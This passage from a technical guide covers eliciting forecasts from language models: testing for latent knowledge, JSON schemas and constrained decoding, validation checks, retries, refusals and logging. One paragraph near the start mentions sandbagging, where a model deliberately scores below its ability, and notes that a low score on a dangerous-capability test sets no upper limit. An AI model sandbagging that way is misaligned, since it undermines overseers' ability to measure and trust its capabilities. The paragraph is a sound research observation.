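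If the gain survives, it may have come from the 70% figure in the prompt. Suppose the old forecasts averaged 55%, while 70% of the drugs won approval. Adding ten percentage points to every forecast would improve the Brier score by 0.02, as long as none went above 100%.

To test this, the analyst can delete the figure and change nothing else in the prompt. If most of the gain disappears, the figure was responsible, although it may have cued information the model learned in training. Changing the figure to a false one, such as 40%, helps distinguish these possibilities. If the forecasts follow the false figure as readily as the true one, the model is taking its base rate from the prompt. The analyst can also add the ten points to the old forecasts and check how much of the improvement this reproduces. A prompt that improves forecasts by supplying useful information is worth keeping, but the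 improvement is not evidence of latent knowledge.

Showing that the model already had the knowledge requires a separate test, like Calderon and colleagues' unfinished articles. The analyst could ask about each drug's trial results in a fresh context, using neither forecasting prompt, and check the answers. If the new prompt brings out this knowledge, forecasts should improve mainly for drugs whose results the model can state correctly. An improvement of 0.04 for those drugs and none for the others would be good evidence of this. An equal improvement for both groups would suggest that the prompt had a more general effect, such as raising every forecast.

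The analyst should compare the groups' improvements rather than their final scores, because well-known drugs may be easier to forecast under any prompt. Even a clear result would show only that the model already held the relevant facts, because it may have first computed the probability while reasoning about them.

A model may still have the knowledge even if no prompt helps, as with the answers that Gekhman and colleagues' models never produced in 1,000 attempts. A model could also perform below its ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Comparing a low score with a separate test of the same knowledge can reveal a gap, but a badly worded question could cause the same gap, so the comparison alone cannot establish intent. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities therefore does not set an upper limit on what the model can do.

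## How asking for JSON changes the answer

Software that uses a model's forecast has to find the number in the reply. A person can easily read "I'd put it at roughly 15%, perhaps a little lower", but a program may not, so developers usually ask for JSON, a text format that gives each value a name. A forecast might look like this:

```json
{
  "reasoning": "The bank has held rates at four meetings in a row, and inflation is still above target.",
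  "probability_percent": 15
}
```

A schema specifies which fields the JSON must have and what each may contain:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "reasoning": {"type": "string"},
    "probability_percent": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 100}
  },
  "required": ["reasoning", "probability_percent"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

This JSON schema requires a text field and a number from 0 to 100, and allows no other fields. In several experiments, the answer format changed how often models were right, although it should not affect the forecast.

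### Three ways to get JSON

The simplest way to get JSON is to describe the format in the prompt. The model may still write a paragraph before the JSON or put it in a code block, so the program reading the replies has to check each one and perhaps ask again.

Constrained decoding enforces the schema while the model generates its answer. Before each token, the software blocks, or masks, every token the schema doesn't allow next and samples from the rest. Many providers offer this as a setting, and developers who run open models can add it themselves. The prompt usually describes the format too.

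The model can also answer in ordinary prose, which a second call then converts to JSON. This costs more, but the model finishes its reasoning before the format constraint applies. In a cheaper variant, the model reasons freely and the constraint applies only to a short piece of JSON at the end of the same reply.

### What masking does to the probabilities

If p(v) is the model's probability for the next token v, the constrained probability, as given in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026), is

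q(v) = p(v) / Z if the schema allows v, and 0 otherwise

where Z is the total probability of all the allowed tokens. Dividing by Z makes the remaining probabilities sum to one.

Suppose a schema has only a number field. Without the schema, the model would have a 0.60 probability of starting to reason, a 0.25 probability of writing "7" (the start of 70%), and a 0.15 probability of writing "4" (the start of 40%). The schema blocks the reasoning, so Z, the total probability of the allowed options, is 0.40. Dividing by Z raises the probability of "7" to 0.25/0.40 = 0.625 and that of "4" to 0.15/0.40 = 0.375.

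These figures don't depend on what the reasoning would have concluded, because masking discards the answers the model would have reached by reasoning and keeps the relative odds of those it might have given without reasoning. If reasoning would have led to 40% nine times out of ten, the unconstrained model would answer 40% in 0.15 + 0.60 × 0.9 = 69% of runs, but the constrained model would still do so in only 37.5%.

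### Three studies that disagree

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The questions covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles, with a separate writing test. A right answer counted even if its formatting was broken.

For the six open models, there were 144 comparisons between a format and free text on the three reasoning tests, with and without constrained decoding. Accuracy fell significantly in 72 and rose significantly in 4. If format made no difference, chance would produce about seven significant results, split evenly between gains and losses. Chance may well explain the 4 gains, but it can't explain the 72 losses.

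Asking for JSON caused most of the drop in accuracy. On average, the open models answered 61.5% of the questions correctly in free text, 56.4% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 54.3% when the decoder also enforced it. Enforcement had a larger effect on the mathematics questions, where asking for JSON lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 4.3.

Three recent closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) lost almost no accuracy when the prompt asked for a structured format but the decoder didn't enforce it, and on average they did slightly better than in free text. Enforcing JSON didn't hurt them overall either. But enforcing XML cut GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy in mathematics by 59 points, because the model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues suspect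 that its training for structured output focused on JSON.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) viewed constraints more favourably in *Constrained Decoding*. They gave ten open models the same prompt with and without constrained decoding, on tasks that included school mathematics and joining the last letters of several names. Constrained decoding consistently matched or beat unconstrained decoding.

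Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found almost the reverse of Lee and colleagues' pattern. On 200 school mathematics problems, the effect of asking three open models for JSON ranged from a 5.7-point gain in accuracy to a 3.4-point loss. Enforcing JSON then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B.

All three studies tested Qwen3-8B on mathematics with its thinking mode off, so its results can be put side by side. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

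| Study | Questions | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Competition | 84.0 | 74.9 | 68.4 |
| Verma | School | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | School | 88.8 | 56.7 | 90.9 |

In the last row, another model converted the free-text answers into JSON, and the enforced version also limited the answer to a non-negative whole number. Enforcement lowered one model's score by 6.5 points in one comparison and 1.2 points in another, and raised it by 34.2 points in a third.

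### Why the results differ

The 34.2-point gain comes almost entirely from how Nguyen and colleagues scored malformed replies. They counted any reply that did not parse as wrong, including valid JSON wrapped in a code block. Without the constraint, only 62.6% of Qwen3-8B's replies parsed and 56.7% were scored correct, so about 91% of the replies that parsed were correct. With the constraint, nearly all replies parsed, and again about 91% of them were correct. The same calculation for Llama 3 8B gives about 72% with and without the constraint, although its reported accuracy rose from 42.1% to 71.8%.

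That is still a benefit if the software discards output it cannot parse. Lee and colleagues' scoring hides this benefit because they gave credit for correct answers in broken formats. Their approach is better for testing whether a format changes the model's reasoning, while stricter scoring better measures how often a strict program will get a usable answer. Lee and colleagues also found that it is easy to confuse changes in reasoning with failures to read the answer. When they replaced an automatic answer extractor with a model judge on the competition problems, the average loss shrank from 10.1 to 6.6 points, because the extractor had been missing correct answers.

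Some of the other gains came from information in the constraint. In the task of joining last letters, the schema required exactly four letters. One model correctly listed "o, y, a, a" but then wrote "oya", which the constraint turned into "oyaa". When Llama 3 8B reasoned freely before the JSON, enforcing the format alone left its accuracy at 53.6%, while adding the four-letter rule raised it to 71.0%. Limiting a forecast to a range of 0 to 100 gives no similar help, because it rules out 150 but doesn't help the model choose between 40 and 70.

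Nguyen and colleagues also prove that a constraint can't make the right answer less likely if the schema allows that answer. If the model would write the right answer with probability P, the constraint divides P by the value of Z at each step, which is never above one. In the invented example, if 40% is the right answer, the probability of its "4" rises from 0.15 to 0.375. But the proof treats the reasoning as fixed, so it doesn't cover a schema that prevents the model from reasoning. Their own JSON schema started with a reasoning field, so the model could still reason.

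Nguyen and colleagues agree with Lee and colleagues that requesting JSON can hurt performance. Models often did worse when they reasoned inside JSON than when they reasoned freely and added JSON at the end. With constraints in both cases, Qwen3-1.7B got 63.4% of the school problems right when it reasoned inside JSON and 75.8% when it reasoned freely first.

Verma's loss of 25.3 points is harder to explain. The chapter does not list the schema's fields, so it isn't clear whether Llama 3.1 8B could write out its reasoning. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the slightly older Llama 3 8B had a reasoning field and scored only about five points lower with enforced JSON than with free text that another model reformatted. This suggests that constraining such a model need not cause a 25-point loss, although the prompts also differed.

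Length limits can also lower accuracy, and the drop can be mistaken for an effect of the format. In Verma's first run, Qwen3-8B scored 27.2% in free text, far below its usual 90% or so, because thinking mode had been left on and the replies hit the length limit before reaching an answer.

### Hard questions and crowded schemas

The difficulty of the questions probably explains why asking for JSON lowered Qwen3-8B's score by nine points in one study but not at all in another. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave four closed models easy and hard mathematics problems. A JSON prompt changed accuracy by at most four points on the easy problems. On the hard ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% and GPT-4o mini from 62.3% to 34.3%.

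Fan's prompt was far more demanding than Lee and colleagues', which may explain why Fan found a loss for Haiku and they did not. Fan asked for separate fields for the problem, the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the answer. Lee and colleagues asked only for reasoning and an answer, and allowed replies of up to 8,192 tokens. Much of Haiku's loss in Fan's test came from replies that were cut off at the token limit. When Fan asked for the same content in prose, Haiku got 80.7%.

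Fan also tested several ways of getting structured output from GPT-4o mini on 100 hard problems. The model got 60% right in free text and 51% with a setting that guarantees valid JSON but imposes no schema, a difference that could be chance. The long list of fields lowered accuracy to 34%. Forced function calling, in which the model has to fill in the inputs of a function the developer has defined, lowered it to 10%, because in practice the model wrote only the inputs, without reasoning first.

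Asking for JSON may slightly reduce even a very capable model's accuracy when the questions are hard enough. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems, but that is a difference of only seven answers out of 133.

Letting the model reason first and format its answer afterwards recovered most of the lost accuracy in both studies. Haiku's accuracy returned to 82.0% in Fan's tests. Lee and colleagues ran 72 comparisons for open models. Using a second call to format the answer significantly improved accuracy in 42 of them and worsened it in 2, while turning on the models' hidden reasoning improved it in 43 and worsened it in 11.

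### The reasoning field goes first

A model writes JSON from left to right, like any other text. If the number comes before the reasoning field, the reasoning can't influence it and can at best explain a number already chosen. Programs generally treat the order of JSON fields as irrelevant, so a developer may not notice that a library has rearranged them. Developers can check the order in the model's raw output.

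*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) compared several arrangements on four small models, with 20 examples of each of five kinds of task, including arithmetic, logic and filling in a tool's inputs.

| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| JSON requested in the prompt | 31.5% |
| Enforced schema with only an answer | 26.8% |
| Enforced schema with reasoning, then the answer | 36.5% |
| Free reasoning, then JSON | 40.7% |

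Adding a reasoning field to the answer-only schema raised the score by nearly ten points. Reasoning outside the JSON raised it further, but that gain is smaller and less certain because there were so few examples. These models are very small, so the size of the effect probably won't carry over to the models people use for forecasting, but the ranking of the three formats should.

The same order suits a model acting as a judge. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of how much judges' verdicts vary, the judges write an explanation and then choose "A", "B" or "tie".

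Field order matters less for models that reason before the visible answer. Some closed models always do this, while others do it only when the developer turns reasoning on. This reasoning may already have produced a number before the JSON begins. A reasoning field in the JSON is then mainly useful as a record for people to read, and it can be one or two sentences long.

### Field names and units

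The model reads a field's name before it writes the value, and under a strict schema it cannot change a misleading name. A field called "risk" could hold a probability, a loss or a score out of ten. "probability_percent" is better, and "probability_licence_is_lost_percent" is better still if the probability could be taken to mean either losing or keeping the licence.

The unit belongs in the field name because a schema can accept a number in the wrong unit. A model whose forecast is 70% might write 0.7, which the schema at the start of this section would accept as 0.7%. Changing the type from "number" to "integer" could make the error worse. The decoder would block the decimal point after the "0", and JSON doesn't allow another digit after a leading zero, so the forecast would become 0. Masking works one token at a time, so it can block the rest of a number after the model has already written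 the first digit.

Ray reports that a request for a 30-minute meeting produced a valid calendar entry lasting 180 minutes. Over 200 such requests, enforcing the schema reduced the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%, although every entry was valid with or without enforcement.

The best evidence on names comes from *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026). In this study, GPT-4o scored people's explanations of their forecasts for 60 patterns, such as statistical reasoning or extreme confidence, with 0 meaning no sign of the pattern and 2 meaning clear evidence. In the original version, the model wrote each pattern's name next to its score. The researchers then changed the output format in several ways and counted how many scores stayed the same.

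| Change to the output | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No pattern names | 82.0% | 87.7% |
| Scores as words ("zero", "one", "two") | 93.5% | 88.0% |
| No one-sentence summary | 94.5% | 87.7% |

Agreement of 82.0% is lower than it sounds, because a program that always answered 0 would also match roughly 82% of the scores in the full set of explanations, where an average of only about 11 of the 60 patterns scored above 0. Dropping the names changed about 11 scores per explanation, and more than a third of those went from 0 to 2 or from 2 to 0.

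For GPT-4o, this is unlikely to be ordinary variation between runs, because two versions without names, one of which also left out the summary, agreed on 95.4% of scores. Removing the names seems to have pushed the scores in a consistent direction. For Gemini, removing the names made no more difference than the other changes did. Karvetski and colleagues don't test why the names mattered, but GPT-4o may have lost track of its place in a list of 60 unlabelled scores. The comparison doesn't show which set of scores was better, but for a rubric with many criteria it makes sense to keep each name beside its score.

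### Lists of permitted values

A schema can also limit a field to a fixed list of values, called an enum. This suits verdicts and short rating scales, but the list has to include every answer the model might reasonably give. Suppose a judge puts 0.5 on "tie", 0.3 on "A" and 0.2 on "B". If the schema allows only "A" or "B", the probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4, and a judge whose most likely answer was "tie" appears to prefer A. For the same reason, a judge that may lack the evidence to decide needs an option such as "cannot tell".

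The permitted values should also match the words in the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to classify film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative". Limiting the output to those two words left accuracy almost unchanged. When the prompt still specified those words but the decoder allowed only alternatives such as "Good", "Enjoyable", "Bad" or "Disappointing", accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points.

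For a probability, allowing a numeric range is usually better than listing the allowed values, because a list of round values brings back the rounding problems of a coarse scale. Constrained decoding does not remove a model's preference for round numbers, as with the judge in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which scored replies from 0 to 100. The constraint did avoid a problem with an alternative method, which read each score from its first token. That token was a single digit, so 85 would have become 8 and every reply would have failed the quality threshold without any error message.

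### How much of this applies to forecasts

Most of the evidence on how much JSON reduces accuracy comes from mathematics and science questions with known answers. None of these experiments compared the Brier scores of forecasts made with and without JSON. Restricting a model's reasoning may reduce accuracy more on a long calculation, which can fail at any step, than on a forecast that weighs a few pieces of evidence.

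The effects are smaller on tasks that need less calculation. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) asked models to extract facts from source material, and enforcing the schema changed the accuracy of three closed models by −0.7 to +3.3 points. In *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026), where models processed orders, a schema changed the accuracy of four open models by −1.7 to +4.3 points. Only one of those changes was statistically significant, a gain of two points for a model that got nothing right without the schema.

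How much JSON is likely to hurt forecasts also depends on how much reasoning helps them. In Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment with 2024 models, asking for step-by-step reasoning improved the Brier score by at most 0.016, and perhaps not at all. If JSON does harm mainly by reducing reasoning, it may worsen the average Brier score of similar models by about 0.016 or less. A single forecast could still change by much more.

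Enforcing a small JSON schema is a sensible default for a recent model that reasons before it answers. An open model with its reasoning turned off is a better candidate for answering in free text, with a second call to extract the number. That call should receive the finished answer and an instruction to copy the number, but not the original question or news articles, so that it is less likely to make a new forecast.

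## Checking the structured output

A reply can follow its schema exactly and still contain a number that shouldn't be used. Several simple checks catch most of these errors, but each misses some.

Suppose a company asks a model how likely it is that a ransomware attack will stop its billing system for more than a day next year, and what such an outage would cost. The reply might look like this:

```json
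{
  "reason": "About 2 in 10 similar companies had such an outage last year, but this one has better backups.",
  "probability_percent": 15,
  "evidence_rating_0_to_5": 3,
  "cost_if_outage_p5_usd": 80000,
  "cost_if_outage_p50_usd": 400000,
  "cost_if_outage_p95_usd": 6000000
}
```

The last three fields are percentiles for the cost of an outage, if one happens. The model gives a 5% chance that the cost is less than $80,000, a 50% chance that it is less than $400,000 and a 95% chance that it is less than $6 million. The rating is the model's score for the quality of the evidence.

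### Four checks on one record

| Check | A failure it catches | A failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reply parse as JSON? | The reply stops before the closing brace | The probability is the text "about 15" |
| Does it match the schema? | The probability is the text "about 15" | The 5th percentile is higher than the 50th |
| Are the values possible? | The 5th percentile is higher than the 50th | The probability is 85, the chance of no outage |
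| Does the number agree with the reason? | The reason calls an outage unlikely, but the probability is 85 | The true figure was 2 in 100 companies, not 2 in 10 |

Parsing does not catch every error. Python's standard JSON parser accepts NaN ("not a number"), which is not legal JSON. NaN is neither below 0 nor above 100, so a rule that rejects values outside those limits lets it through. A safer rule accepts only values from 0 to 100. If a reply contains the same field twice, the parser keeps the last value without a warning.

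Standard JSON Schema can limit each field separately but cannot require one field to be smaller than another. Ordinary code is therefore needed to check that percentiles are in order and that shares sum to 100%. Three shares rounded to whole percentages can sum to 99 or 101, but a sum of 97 means something else went wrong. The sum cannot show whether the model attached the right share to each outcome.

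Units are harder to check. A program that multiplies every value below 1 by 100 would correct a 0.15 that was meant as 15%, but it would also turn a forecast of 0.5% into 50%. It is better to flag such values and check them against the stated reason or the other replies to the same prompt.

Comparing fields can also reveal a misread condition, like the one in the ransom case. With a 15% chance of an outage, the median cost over all possible years is zero, because most years have no outage. If the model returns percentiles of 0, 0 and 500,000, it has probably included the years without an outage.

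To check whether the number matches the reason, a second model can read the reason alone and decide whether it describes the event as likely or unlikely. This works best for choosing records to review, because deleting every flagged record can remove more good forecasts than bad ones. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 records have a reversed probability, and the second model catches 18 of them but also flags 5% of the good records. It then flags 67 records, 49 of which are good.

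Ray's experiment with very small models shows why the share of valid replies is a poor measure of quality. Enforcing a schema that contained only an answer raised that share from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of replies that were both valid and right fell slightly, from 12.0% to 11.0%. The share that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

### What the providers guarantee

The main providers promise replies that match the schema, but they support different parts of the JSON Schema standard. The table is based on the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google guides, all titled *Structured outputs*, as they stood between August and October 2026.

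| Provider | Minimum and maximum for numbers | Effect of an unsupported feature |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Supported, except on fine-tuned models | The request fails with an error |
| Anthropic | Not supported | The request fails with an error |
| Google | Supported | The model ignores the feature |

A schema that limits a probability to between 0 and 100 causes an error if a developer sends it to Anthropic unchanged. Most of the company's helper libraries avoid the error by moving the limits into the field's description, where the model can read them but is not forced to follow them. Some helpers then check the reply against the original limits, but at least one does not, so a probability of 150 could get through. According to Databricks' *Structured outputs*, that company's service also does not enforce limits on length or size.

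Anthropic lists several other exceptions. A reply may not match the schema if the model refuses or reaches the length limit. A value from a fixed list may come back with different capitalization, so a program should ignore case when comparing values. The model writes all required fields before any optional ones. If "reason" is optional and the probability is required, the reason comes after the probability even when the schema lists it first, so it can't influence the number.

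*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six constrained-decoding systems on thousands of real schemas. It recorded how many schemas each system accepted and how often the reply to an accepted schema was valid. The table gives percentages for two of its collections, one of function-calling schemas and one of GitHub schemas with 30 to 100 fields.

| System | Functions: accepted | Functions: valid if accepted | GitHub: accepted | GitHub: valid if accepted |
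|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 100 | 90 | 100 | 38 |
| Guidance | 98 | 98 | 79 | 87 |
| Llamacpp | 98 | 97 | 77 | 74 |
| Outlines | 99 | 96 | 72 | 40 |
| XGrammar | 100 | 93 | 79 | 66 |
| OpenAI | 89 | 100 | 13 | 92 |
| Gemini | 86 | 100 | under 1 | – |

OpenAI and Gemini accepted fewer schemas, but their output nearly always complied with those they accepted. The comparison with the other systems is not entirely fair, because those ran on a model with only a billion parameters, and any schema that took more than 40 seconds to process counted as a failure. The services have also changed since early 2025. For a record with six fields, the results on function schemas are the better guide, and most systems handled those schemas well.

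Geng and colleagues also used the official JSON Schema test suite, which covers 45 categories of features, to see what mistakes the four open systems made. XGrammar allowed some invalid output in 38 categories, and Guidance did so in one. But Guidance failed to process at least one schema in 25 categories, compared with three for XGrammar.

The opposite mistake, blocking a value that the schema allows, is harder to notice because every reply is still valid. A developer can test for it by asking the model to copy a few unusual but valid records, such as one with a probability of 0.5, and checking that they come back unchanged.

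A service's behaviour can also change suddenly. A developer reports in *Structured Output Schema Validation Changed Without Notice* (2026) that OpenAI's service began rejecting a schema it had accepted for weeks. Users in a Google forum thread, *Structured output not working via the OpenAI compatible layer*, describe Gemini returning the wrong field names from 28 October 2025. OpenAI's *Invalid Structured Output Responses* (2024) acknowledges a fault that lasted nearly 90 minutes. These are isolated reports, but running a validator on every reply adds almost no work, and Google advises developers to check the values in their own code anyway.

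### Coherence across records

Two records can each pass all these checks and still contradict each other. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and gives 0.5 to the event not happening. As in the earlier Dutch book, a bettor who pays 60 cents and 50 cents for $1 bets on the two outcomes is certain to lose 10 cents.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether such contradictions can show how good a forecaster is before any question resolves. They took questions from the prediction platforms Manifold and Metaculus, generated others from news articles, and used GPT-4o to combine them into sets of logically related questions. Eight models from 2024 forecast each question separately, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

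The table's third column gives the share of platform question sets on which OpenAI's o1-mini was clearly inconsistent. The last two columns give the correlation, across forecasters, between inconsistency and the Brier score. A positive value means the more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Relation | Condition | o1-mini violations | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions |
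|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A reworded) | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And–or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
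| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 60% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The same rule for three events | 30% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

These figures use a score based on betting. The forecasts serve as opening prices in a market where each price moves as the bettor trades. Moving a price from F to p earns the bettor ln(p/F) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − F)) if it does not. The violation score is the largest profit that the bettor can guarantee. For a forecast a of an event and a forecast b of its negation, it is

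V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5 score 0.010, just enough to count as a violation. The profit is smaller than 10 cents because the prices move against the bettor. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 is also ten percentage points away from 1, but those forecasts score 0.057. The measure penalizes the difference between 1% and 11% more than the difference between 50% and 60%.

Paleka and colleagues' second score measures how far the forecasts are from those of a forecaster who runs many simulations and counts how often each event happens. The overall correlations were higher with this score, at 0.85 for platform questions and 0.66 for news questions.

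Some of o1-mini's violations may be ordinary variation between runs. It failed the negation check only slightly more often than the paraphrase check, which asks the same question in different words. Without knowing how much its answers vary when the identical question is repeated, we can't tell how much of the inconsistency is a failure of logic.

### How far coherence predicts accuracy

The correlations compare whole forecasters, so they don't show that a consistent pair of forecasts is more accurate than an inconsistent pair from the same model. They also come from few forecasters. With twelve, for example, a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.83. Better models also tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. A model's error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had a correlation of 0.55 with its Brier score on the platform questions and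 0.38 on the news questions. Consistency predicted accuracy somewhat better than MMLU error rate did, but not by a wide margin on the betting score.

Some of the checks are also easy to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster who always says 50% satisfies seven of the ten conditions, failing only the "but" check and the two conditional checks. Under the betting score, these three checks correlated most strongly with accuracy on the news questions. That may be because a model that stays near 50% passes the other checks without being accurate. If there is room for only one or two checks, the conditional ones are probably the ones to start with.

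A forecaster can pass all ten and still be badly wrong, because the rules only compare its forecasts with each other. For example, a model might give a 30% chance of an outage within six months, 50% within a year and 50% for no outage within a year. These numbers are consistent with each other, but they could all be based on the same false assumption, such as that the company has no backups.

Making forecasts consistent does not reliably make them more accurate either. Paleka and colleagues built a program that asked GPT-4o mini related questions and replaced its answers with the nearest consistent ones, as measured by the betting score. The new forecasts were more consistent on the relations the program used, but not reliably on others, and not reliably more accurate. This result is compatible with the small gain in Brier score from averaging two inconsistent answers. For forecasts of 0.6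 and 0.5, that gain is only 0.0025, which is easy to miss in an experiment.

Putting related questions in one prompt makes the answers more coherent, but that coherence is then weaker evidence that the model understands the subject. An analyst can put the related questions in one prompt for the final forecasts and also ask a sample of them, each in its own prompt, to test whether the answers are still coherent.

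### Repair, retry or leave missing

When a record fails a check, the program can repair it, ask the model again or leave the value missing. Repair is safe when the reply has only one sensible meaning. For example, removing the code block markers around the JSON or correcting the capitals in "Cannot Tell" doesn't change the answer.

Other repairs introduce false data. Suppose the example reply hits the length limit just before the last zero of 6000000. A tool that adds the missing brace produces a valid record with a 95th percentile of $600,000. This is a tenth of the model's figure but still higher than the median, so the record passes the order check. Sorting out-of-order percentiles and changing 150% to 100% are just as risky, because they hide a sign that the model misinterpreted the question.

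Retrying until a reply is valid can bias the result. Suppose half of a model's runs would forecast 20% and the other half 60%, so the average would be 40% if every run finished. The runs that would forecast 60% reason for longer, and 70% of them hit the length limit before giving a valid reply, compared with 10% of the others. Of every 100 first attempts, 45 give a valid 20% and 15 give a valid 60%, so the valid replies average 30%. Retrying the other 40 until they are valid produces the same mix of answers, so the average stays at 30%.

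Leaving the failures out also gives 30%, but recording them as missing lets the analyst see that 40% of the runs failed and look for the cause. Here the remedy is a higher length limit. If only the format is wrong, a second call can convert the finished answer. Retries are harmless when the failure has nothing to do with the answer, as with a lost network connection.

Retrying after a failed check on the values needs more care, because the program is then selecting forecasts based on their content. The program should retry with the original prompt in a fresh context and stop after a fixed number of attempts. A wrong answer that passes the checks won't trigger a retry.

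### Refusals

Schoenegger and colleagues planned 15,200 forecasts for their first experiment but got 14,781, because the models refused to give the other 419 (2.8%). GPT-4o refused most often (4.32%) and Llama 3.1 405B least often (0.76%). The researchers did not ask again, and they left the missing forecasts out of the analysis.

The prompt that allowed models to decline accounted for 38% of the refusals, losing about 159 of its 400 forecasts. The other 37 prompts, including the control, lost about seven each. If the missing forecasts would have had Brier scores averaging 0.10 better or worse than the control's, including them would change an ordinary prompt's average by less than 0.002. It would change the result for the prompt that allowed refusals by about 0.04, nearly three times the best prompt's gain of 0.014 in the mixed model. The result for that prompt therefore applies only to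 the questions the models answered.

Refusals can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions with an average Brier score of 0.18 and refuses the ten hardest, on which it would have scored 0.40. A second model answers everything, scoring 0.17 on the 90 and 0.35 on the ten, for an average of 0.188. The second model is better on both groups of questions but has the worse published score. Comparing the models only on questions that both answered removes this problem but leaves out the hard questions, so the analyst should also report how many forecasts are missing and on which topics.

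The schema itself can cause refusals. Anthropic warns that a field asking for the model's step-by-step reasoning may trigger one, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead. This should reduce accuracy only slightly with models that reason before they answer.

A schema can also lead a model to give a number when declining would be more honest. OpenAI warns that a model may invent values for required fields when the input is unrelated to them. Allowing null lets the model decline, but it may do so often, as the results from the prompt that allowed models to decline show. Some uncertainty is normal in a forecast, so it makes sense to reserve null for questions that lack essential information, such as a deadline, and to state that rule in the prompt.

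### What to log

The log should include every attempt, because a file of accepted records can't show how many attempts failed or why. Ray's test program stores the prompt, the schema, the raw reply and the results of its checks for each attempt. For forecasts and ratings, a useful entry contains:

- the question's identifier, the attempt number, and the date and time
- the full prompt as sent, including any other items in the batch and their order
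- the schema as sent, since a helper library may have removed some of its limits
- the exact model version, the temperature, the reasoning setting and the length limit
- the raw reply and the provider's reason for stopping, such as a normal end, a refusal or the length limit
- the result of each check, and the version of the code that ran it
- the value before and after any repair, and the value finally used

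The reason the model stopped needs its own field because a refusal may not be returned as an error. Anthropic's service returns refusals with the same status code as successful replies, so a program that checks only that code would count refusals as answers. Saving the raw replies lets an analyst who later finds a mistake in the checks rerun the corrected checks on the old data without querying the model again.

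## Measuring how much the number varies

A forecast can pass every check in the last section and still depend heavily on chance or on the wording of the prompt. Running the same prompt several times shows how much the answers vary by chance, but not how much they depend on the wording or anything else that stays the same between runs.

In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of 127 genes whose activity seemed to differ between lung tumours and lymph nodes. Each model had to pick the 20 genes most likely to show a real difference. Over ten runs at temperature 0, each model gave nearly the same list every time. A second prompt gave slightly different instructions. GPT-5.2's lists under the two prompts shared 17 genes, Gemini's shared 3, and Claude's were identical.

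The two prompts differ slightly in meaning, although Riasat calls them semantically equivalent. Under the first, the model should use both the size of the difference and the statistical evidence for it. Under the second, it should go mainly by size and use the evidence only to break ties. Gemini's list may have changed simply because the instructions did. Under an almost identical version of the first prompt, its list matched a ranking by statistical evidence alone, so switching to size could well have replaced most of the genes. (Two random lists of 20 from 127 genes would share about three.) Claude's result is more worrying because its list stayed the same despite the change in instructions. In another test, Claude named 20 genes per run that weren't in the table.

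The study is therefore weak evidence about rewording, but it shows that a model can repeat the same mistake in every run. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) describes a pilot in which a judge scored 20 answers twice and gave each answer the same score both times. The repeat reliability was 1.000, the maximum, but a bad judge that repeated its scores exactly would have had the same reliability.

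### Rewording without changing the question

A fair test of wording uses prompts that define the same quantity. In the earlier outage example, "stop the billing system for more than a day" and "keep the billing system down for over 24 hours" should get the same probability. "Hit the billing system" should get a higher one, because it also covers attacks that cause shorter outages.

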